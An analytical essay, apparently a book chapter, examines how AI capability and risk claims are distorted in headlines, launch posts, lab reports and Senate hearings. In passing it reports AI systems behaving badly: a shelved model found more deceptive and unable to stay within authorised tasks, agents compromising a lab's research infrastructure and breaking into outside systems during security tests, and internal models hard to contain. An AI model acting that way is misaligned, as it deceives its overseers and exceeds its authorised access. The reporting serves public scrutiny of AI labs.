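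Headlines distorted this result in both directions. Martínez cites one from Forbes, "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar", which described bar candidates as lawyers. The "didn't ace" headline, a year later, could leave readers thinking that GPT-4 had done badly. But by Martínez's figures, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd, which he called impressive. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and neither the 90th percentile nor the 45th describes the models lawyers can use today.

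### o3: which model, under which conditions?

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, original mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a model called o3 and said it could solve more than 25% of them. Most rival models solved about 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%.

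| | December announcement | April test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Tester | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Model | A version from before release | The released version |
| Computing | "Aggressive" settings | Possibly much less |
| Problems | FrontierMath as it stood in 2024 | An updated set |

At least three things had changed at once, and nobody has published a test that separates their effects. One was the computing power used. According to Gülen (2025), OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen had said from the start that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means that it used a great deal of computing power while answering. The version of o3 had also changed. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou described the released version as more optimised for speed and real-world use.

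ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives some idea of how much extra computing can raise a score on a different test, a set of abstract puzzles. The preview model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. The gain might be larger or smaller on mathematics problems.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. A reader who looked past the headline number could therefore have estimated the product's score well four months before its release. The 25% was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it became an inflated claim when people took it to describe the o3 they could use.

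The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only when the company announced o3's record score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. This is not evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but outsiders couldn't rule that out from the December score alone.

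The problems were also not all as hard as their reputation suggested. About a quarter were at the level of undergraduate work or school olympiads, so a score of 25% didn't by itself show that o3 could do research mathematics.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the test's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Both o3 scores came from the older version and may have been somewhat too low, since a wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong. Scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable. Despite the 10% score, the benchmark did not stay difficult for long, and by September 2026 a newer model had solved nearly all of its hardest tier.

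### Ways to flatter a comparison

Epoch AI and OpenAI tested o3 differently, but neither was trying to make the other look bad. In a launch post, however, a company with an interest in the result also chooses the test conditions, and it can favor its own model in several ways without reporting a false number.

In a launch announcement, a lab can prompt its own model better than the models it is compared with. In July 2024 Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, examined OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, which reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step, while its rivals' scores came from tests without that help. When tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but didn't make clear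 that the other models had been tested without it.

Prompting can change a model's score considerably. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam with only a request to answer, it got 70.9% right. With worked examples and a detailed prompt, it got 79.5%. That moved it from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th, a bigger change than the one from comparing it with July's candidates instead of February's.

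A company can also compare its new model with an outdated version of a competitor's. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had got higher scores for GPT-4. Chan, who had used all these models, thought Opus was slightly better, so Anthropic's conclusion may have been right even though its table supported it only weakly.

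The choice of benchmarks matters for the same reason. OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included six of the ten standard benchmarks from Anthropic's post on Claude 3. Chan reasonably wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the other four, but this is only a suspicion.

Repeated attempts can raise a score the most. Suppose two models each solve 10% of a 100-problem benchmark with one attempt per problem. The first has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while the second has a 50% chance on 20 of the problems and no chance on the other 80. The tester then allows more attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right.

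| Attempts per problem | Score of the first model | Score of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |
| 8 | 57% | 20% |

The first model has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of failing all eight attempts at a problem, so it solves 57% of the problems. Extra attempts soon stop helping the second model, because it has already solved every problem it can. A developer that gave its own model eight attempts and a rival's model only one could turn a tie on single-attempt scores into a lead of 10 to 47 points. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so a reader who knows only the single-attempt score can't work out the eight-attempt score.

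As with Google DeepMind's recalculated score, the best of eight attempts is a fair measure only when users can pick out the right answer themselves. OpenAI also chose its unicorn story from ten attempts, but most readers didn't know that.

Such choices can also make a model look safer than it is. Chan cites a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped students and experts with five stages of designing a biological weapon. The experts did better with GPT-4 at all five stages, and the students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate experiments and applied a stricter statistical standard to each, as researchers should when they run many unrelated tests. It reported no significant effect. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement was significant.

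Chan's objection seems right, because someone planning an attack has to complete every stage, and a little help with each adds up. But his summary, that GPT-4 makes it easier for people with some expertise to "develop bioweapons", overstates the result. The study covered only design, and a statistically significant effect can be small.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems: what did the model do?

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature.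 Weil deleted the post.

The word "found" caused the trouble because it can mean either working out a solution or coming across an existing one. Weil's verb was correct in the second sense, but "previously unsolved" forced readers to take it in the first. Days earlier, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had praised GPT-5's skill at literature search and made clear that it had discovered that one of the problems had been solved twenty years before. Weil, the executive, left out that qualification.

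Some of the mockery that followed understated what GPT-5 had done. The model had found proofs that the person who maintains the list had missed, which is useful because mathematicians can waste months on a problem that somebody has already solved. To judge any claim about AI and mathematics, a reader needs to know whether the model found an existing proof, helped a person with one or produced one itself, and who checked the result.

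AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some of the most famous in either field, so the episode doesn't show what AI can do now. Anyone who still cites it to show that AI only looks up old proofs understates the evidence by more than Weil overstated it.

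## Comparing executives' statements with their companies' own measurements

Thomas Bloom could correct Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems because he ran the list Weil was describing. Outsiders have no similar record to check claims about work inside a laboratory, such as how much of the research its AI now does. Often the best check is another document from the same company where its researchers measured something close to what the executive described.

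Checking an executive's statement means finding the company's closest measurement and seeing whether the two cover the same period, use words in the same sense and describe the same part of the company's work. If they don't, they may not contradict each other. Suppose an executive at the company that makes Larch 3, an invented AI model, said "Larch does half our research", and the company's researchers had found that Larch completed half the tasks people gave it. If people gave it only a tenth of their tasks, the measurement would support a claim of about a twentieth.

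### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, explained that this meant an AI that could handle entire research projects on its own. That description fits the 2028 goal better, but a quick reader could easily have thought it also applied to the intern-level assistant.

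On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It used "research intern" to mean AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days.

OpenAI published the closest measurement ten weeks later, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table compares the definition with the report's main results, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure for human interventions comes from OpenAI's September post.

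| Part of the definition | Nearest measurement | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined research tasks | Agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March | How many of these tasks were well defined |
| Under human direction | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention | How much help each intervention gave |
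| Tasks of a few days | Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October | The success rate on tasks lasting days |

The 46% alone doesn't show that OpenAI missed its goal. It counts only tasks that agents finished without help, while OpenAI's definition of an intern allows human direction, which human interns also need.

Task length is a bigger problem for OpenAI's claim. Its definition includes tasks of a few days, but the longest tasks it discusses in the text of the September post take four to eight hours. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate from 46% to 35%, or by about a quarter. As a crude extrapolation, if two more doublings had the same effect, agents would finish about 20% of tasks that take a person two to four working days. The same calculation for March gives about 4%.

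OpenAI's definition doesn't set a minimum success rate, so 20% might be enough, and the rate would presumably be higher with human help. The announcement and the November figures can therefore both be true. But OpenAI attributed its conclusion to its measurements, and the figures it gave in the text don't cover the hardest part of its definition.

The intern is also a much smaller achievement than the automated researcher planned for 2028. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that Epoch AI's early answer, based on a test called InnovationEval, is "No".

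Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the September post came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post about the dangers of faster AI progress. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agent use. These warnings suggest that the September post was more than an advertisement.

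### One report, several headlines

A reporter could accurately have written that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79%, 46% or 25% of their work, because all three figures appear in the November report.

| Figure | Work it covers | What a reader may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Monitoring training runs, to see whether a model's training is going as planned | Agents can do most AI research |
| 46% | Delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours | Agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research |
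| 25% | Writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users | Agents are poor programmers |

TechRadar used different figures to present one article, Udinmwen (2026), depending on where a reader sees it. One headline is *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the page's own title, agents finish 46% of "multi-hour research tasks", and the short description for social media adds that they fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. "Multi-hour" is slightly too broad, because the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. The page's title also mentions top researchers whose agents cost $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the $2,400 that The Rundown AI reports for the median researcher. Both sums are based on OpenAI's list prices for customers, not what the company itself paid.

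OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated during the year, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose agents did only monitoring and inference code, and all year they succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code tasks. If monitoring grew from 10% of their tasks to 39%, their overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI had reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If tasks also became harder within each length category, the agents improved by more than the figures suggest.

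OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in the September post and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If it did the same in November, and a fifth of sessions were unclear, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be from 37% to 57%.

The report's interviews would support other headlines too. The people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. "Humans still have the ideas" was therefore a fair summary for GPT-6 Astra but doubtful for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later.

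In the September post, OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of combined agent running time for every eight hours a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. But on his blog, the investor Tunguz (2026) called it OpenAI's "3x claim" and introduced it with the idea that AI should make people three times more productive, which OpenAI hadn't claimed. He later questioned whether the gain was just a machine working longer hours.

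By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, an increase of over 80% in about two months. This measures how long agents ran, which is not the same as how productive OpenAI's researchers were. OpenAI's November report lists agent usage under "Inputs", together with labour costs, and lists experiments and model capability under "Outputs", so the meaning of a number quoted from the report depends on which heading it came under.

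### Google DeepMind and recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported little sign of this in its own pace of work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

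Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a person can direct a change without typing most of it. Google's internal index of model capability had also risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

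In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the headline of DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), RSI became the whole explanation, with Kavukcuoglu answering "because of RSI" to the question of why Gemini is suddenly good again.

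Both statements could have been true when they were made. Google's safety post about Argon, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* by Dragan and Popa (2026), came out on 13 October, nearly seven weeks before the interview. In that time, the laboratory may have changed how it worked or started to see results from earlier changes. But seven weeks is a short time for AI to go from causing no significant acceleration to being a major cause of progress.

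The News International defines recursive self-improvement very broadly, as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. By this definition, a programmer who uses Gemini to fix an error in Gemini's training code is taking part in it. Many readers will imagine something stronger, in which AI improves itself with little human help and progress keeps getting faster. Kavukcuoglu doesn't seem to have meant that. Two days earlier, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he thought full recursive self-improvement was still far away. He had also said that agents controlled some of the laboratory's computing power and ran experiments with it. Google DeepMind has not revealed how much they control.

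The scope differs as well. Google's October finding concerned the whole process of research, from the idea to the finished model, and speeding up one part may hardly affect the total. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as users of an older model, Opus 4.6, did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If such work took up 30% of a research project and nothing else changed, the whole project would go only about 15% faster. Even if the work took no time, the gain would be 43%.

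AI can also be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. Suppose a laboratory improved its models by 10 points last year, but further improvements are harder to find, so the same people would manage only 7 points this year without AI. If AI adds the other 3, progress continues at 10 points a year. The laboratory could then report no acceleration while its chief executive said that AI contributed 30% of the gain, and both statements would be true.

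The two statements can both be true, but they are in tension. In October Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to computing power and investment. If the recent gains Kavukcuoglu described included Argon, he was giving a different cause for the same result, and reconciling the two would require a newer measurement or a list of the models he had in mind. Without either, his remark is weak evidence of acceleration, because Google itself measured no significant acceleration.

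The two statements also had different audiences. Google's finding is in a chapter on the risk of losing control of AI, where rapid acceleration would be bad news. Kavukcuoglu was explaining a success, and DeepTech reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis had declared Google DeepMind no longer a frontier laboratory. Google therefore had a reason to play down AI's contribution in October, and Kavukcuoglu had a reason to play it up in November, though this doesn't show that either did.

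It would be tempting to rank the companies by how far they have automated their research, but their figures measure different things.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% in October | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided |
| Anthropic | 26% in August | Research and development work in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision |
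| Google DeepMind | About 12%, reported in October | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution |

The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic's figure weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. If all three companies used the same measure, any one of them could rank first.

### The evidence that stays inside

Outsiders can compare an executive's statement only with the measurements the company releases. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR much more than it made public. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic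 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible on both safety and competitive grounds. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check how METR weighed it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the question either.

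The public usually learns even less about models that a company decides not to release, because companies normally publish a system card only at launch. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

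The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It also means published system cards are a biased sample, because they describe the models that passed. Someone who read only the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would think alignment at OpenAI had been steadier than it was.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelved model supports this, but releases can slow without research slowing, and OpenAI's September post has data on both. In July the company paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August it put further security restrictions on the unreleased Astra. In the following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell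 by 59.2%. Its researchers then gave 17.2% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%. It would be fair to say that OpenAI restricted its most dangerous model, but saying that it cut back its AI training would overstate the effect of the August restrictions.

Employees know about models that outsiders can't test. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its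 releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

This testimony is important, but it is far from a full restatement because it leaves out the model versions, the tests and the number of failures. A reader can't tell whether a model was "hard to control" once in a thousand attempts or most of the time, and "many" could mean thirty people or several hundred. The testimony fits Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are among the most doubtful about it. It is a strong reason to ask both companies for their test results, but weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model is.

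### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators such as METR depend on people inside the companies who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

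The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send or how to send it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI had treated similar earlier breaches.

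The dismissals could affect OpenAI's later figures, though they don't show that any of its published ones are wrong. An employee who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may have fewer of them, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. An outside assessment is therefore more useful if the evaluator states who chose the staff it spoke to and whether those staff could speak without the company's approval.

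### Selling shares

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's assessment and five days before the Axios report. The offering was the largest initial public offering on record, at about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). With so much money at stake, a company has a reason to make its models sound powerful. It also has a reason to describe their dangers, because investors can sue if the prospectus, the document that offers the shares for sale, leaves out a serious risk.

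A prospectus and a launch post may therefore describe the same model very differently without either being false. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, usually with "may" or "could", and readers can learn little from a long list about which risks are likely. A launch post selects favorable facts instead, though Anthropic's reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April was also a striking advertisement for the model's abilities.

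Checking how both documents describe one known event is more useful than comparing their general tone. One candidate is the July incident in which Anthropic's models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. A prospectus that reported the incident as a past event would give investors the same claim the public had already heard. One that warned only that models "could" gain such access would deflate the claim by presenting a known event as a possibility, however alarming the other listed risks might be. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Facebook of this kind of deflation because it told investors that others might misuse its users' data when it knew somebody already had.

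Share sales also affect how much weight to give employees' statements. Employees who own shares in their company stand to lose money if the public comes to believe that its best models can't be released, so their doubts are more credible than their enthusiasm. This argument is weaker for the employees in the Axios report, because readers can't tell who they are or what they own.

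## Following a claim into hearings, letters and briefings

The employees who spoke to Axios were anonymous, so nobody can compare their warnings with what their companies told Congress. Public hearings are easier to study because transcripts record both a witness's claim and a legislator's version of it. Letters provide a similar record, but private briefings leave hardly any, so disputes about them are hard to settle.

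### Six Senate hearings

Leach, who paired Altman's and Blumenthal's remarks about curing cancer, studied six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She listed each witness's affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve the national interest by building it.

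Under the first theme, she concluded that senators often dropped the uncertainty in industry testimony and spoke as if the claims had been proven. She based this on examples such as Altman's "aren't yet capable" and Blumenthal's "enormously productive uses".

She didn't count how often this happened, and her examples support a narrower conclusion. In one, Senator Dick Durbin spoke of AI's "positive potential" and said drug companies "could use the technology" to find treatments. Blumenthal also opened the July 2023 hearing by mentioning the "potential for benefits in curing diseases", according to the transcript by Hendrix. Both senators kept a general word of doubt but not Altman's specific statement about what his systems couldn't yet do, which would have been more useful to someone writing a law.

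Leach also describes these beliefs as passing from industry to senators, but in some of her examples the senator spoke first. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA said "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and she presents Senator Cory Booker as using the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. She also presents Senator Chris Coons, who spoke at the first hearing about competing with Chinese values, as taking up a theme from industry. One of her industry examples is a remark by Dally that she assigns to the first hearing, though her appendix lists him only at the third. Coons may have been responding to Altman and an IBM executive, who did testify at the first.

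The number of industry witnesses is also unclear. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight as purely from the tech industry. Another five have a mixed label or used to work in the industry, which would bring the total to 13, or 62%. That is close to ten in sixteen, but it counts Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus as industry witnesses. Bengio called in his testimony for licences and limits on access to powerful AI. Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is therefore too strong.

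Leach is the only author, and she doesn't report having anyone else check her coding. She is also openly critical of AI, writing that models copy instead of learning and that the technology will never live up to its hype. This view may make her quicker to interpret a senator's optimism as a misunderstanding. Her conclusion also leaves out qualifications she quoted earlier in the paper, much as she says the senators did. She writes that participants suggested AI "will contribute" to curing cancer, citing Altman, and that it is worth at least $14 quadrillion, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Altman had said "one day", and Russell had begun with "If we succeed".

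Her study is good evidence that doubts can disappear in a hearing, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often this happens. A stronger study would find every later repetition of each capability claim in the testimony and have two people independently record which qualifications remained.

### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

The July 2023 hearing also produced one of the most widely repeated warnings about AI. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that AI systems at the time could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added adequate guardrails.

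Amodei was among the first to shorten this claim. When he spoke, he left out the condition about guardrails, though he soon added that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models. He had written that AI could widen the range of people with "the technical capability" to conduct a large attack, but when speaking he described AI as "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". The spoken claim is stronger, because many people who are capable of an attack would never carry one out. He was probably saving time, since opening statements are short.

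Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, gave his own version of the forecast. He told the witnesses that "a number of you have put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers. He added that it might be shorter, because the number of chips, their speed and the quality of the algorithms were all increasing so fast. But Amodei had used the same three trends to argue that AI was advancing quickly enough to justify his forecast, so Blumenthal seems to have counted the same evidence twice.

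Fox News stayed close to what Amodei had said, while Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported only the early end of his range. The Washington Times (2023) presented the risk as a prediction.

| Version | When | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in writing | Two to three years | A "substantial risk" that AI could fill in every missing step, without adequate safeguards |
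| Amodei, aloud | Two to three years | The same risk, with no condition about safeguards |
| Blumenthal | Two years, perhaps less | Some of the worst biological dangers appear |
| Fox News | Possibly "just a few years away" | AI gives bad actors the capacity for biological attacks |
| Indianapolis Business Journal | "In as little as two years" | People could use AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons |
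| The Washington Times | "Not-too-distant future" | AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons |

Other outlets broadened the claim. The opening of Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentions "weapons of mass destruction", which include nuclear and chemical weapons. Anthropic's study had covered biology, and Amodei only suspected that similar misuse might be possible in other fields. The full headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) includes the claim that the risk "could cause human extinction", but Amodei had put threats to humanity as a whole in a separate, long-term category.

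Little of the evidence behind the original claim was public. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months, but Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He gave no model version, number of trials or measure of success. He had a good reason, since publishing the details might have helped somebody make a weapon. He did report that the officials Anthropic had briefed "found our results disquieting", but without the details behind their reaction.

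The forecast also depended on a judgement that nobody could check, about how many steps in weapons production a future model could fill in. The phrase "straightforward extrapolation" made this judgement sound like arithmetic. Amodei described a model's power as roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his growth rates, the product would increase between about 6 and 20 times a year, or between 32 and 8,000 times over two to three years. Even an exact figure wouldn't have been enough to calculate how many steps the resulting model could fill in.

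Amodei's forecast of two to three years covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026, and later assessments suggest that he was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI made precautionary decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent in May and July 2025 respectively, around the start of that period. Two months after the period ended, Anthropic reached the firmer conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon.

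None of those verdicts establishes that AI can "fill in all the missing pieces", which is a stronger claim than "meaningfully help". Anthropic made the forecast and two of the three verdicts. The absence of an attack would not refute Amodei, because his written warning was about a world without adequate safeguards, and both companies added some safeguards. Anyone who still quotes "incompletely and unreliably" to describe today's AI understates what the companies have since concluded.

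### The "black box" that nobody had opened

In November 2023, four months after Amodei's testimony, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter that made a much more reassuring claim. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack were among those who signed it. The firm later repeated the claim in evidence to the House of Lords.

The claim concerned the "black box" problem, which is that researchers can't see why an AI model reaches its conclusions. They may therefore struggle to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would do so elsewhere. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, quotes the firm as telling people who raised this problem that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

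Andreessen Horowitz was overstating what researchers could do, which made AI sound less dangerous. The best-known recent advance had come in October 2023, when Anthropic researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into parts, many of which match a recognisable concept. But they used it on a small model with only one layer, and commercial models have dozens.

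The conclusion about open-source models wouldn't have followed even if the problem had been solved. Anyone who downloads such a model can alter it, so someone would still have to inspect each altered copy and persuade its owner to fix any problems they found.

Specialists rejected the claim. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models work inside), called it "massively against the scientific consensus". The advocacy website's paraphrase of the researchers' response, which ends "are you crazy?", is livelier than Nanda's words but has the same meaning. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim.

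Lovely calls the claim a lie and the retraction a confession. The retraction shows that the claim was false, but not that Casado knew this when the firm sent it. Carmack also conceded that the claim was wrong and said he hadn't proofread the letter, so carelessness explains at least one signature. It is harder to excuse Casado for keeping the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline for months after retracting it, as Lovely reports he did.

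Some researchers thought Anthropic shared the blame. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, argued that Anthropic oversold its interpretability research and that this seemed to have led to the firm's claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always been clear that much remained to be done, and that the mistake was the firm's own. Casper called these points "basically fair" but maintained that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the misconception. That sentence can't have influenced the letter to Biden, because Anthropic published it six months after the letter. Anthropic's October 2023 announcements might have, but only if a reader overlooked that the model had one layer.

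Later work confirmed that the problem remained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., September 2025), whose co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out what the field had yet to solve. Three months later, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models in favour of methods it could test on practical safety tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he still called models "mysterious black boxes".

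The White House and the House of Lords therefore received an investor's confident claim about a research field, which researchers in that field would have contradicted. One call to an interpretability researcher would have exposed the error. Amodei's forecast was much harder to check, because the evidence was secret and the event had not yet happened.

### What the Casar letters said

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and other House Democrats sent three letters about the break-ins. One asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings, and the other two went to the companies. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that most coverage dealt only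 with the letter to Johnson.

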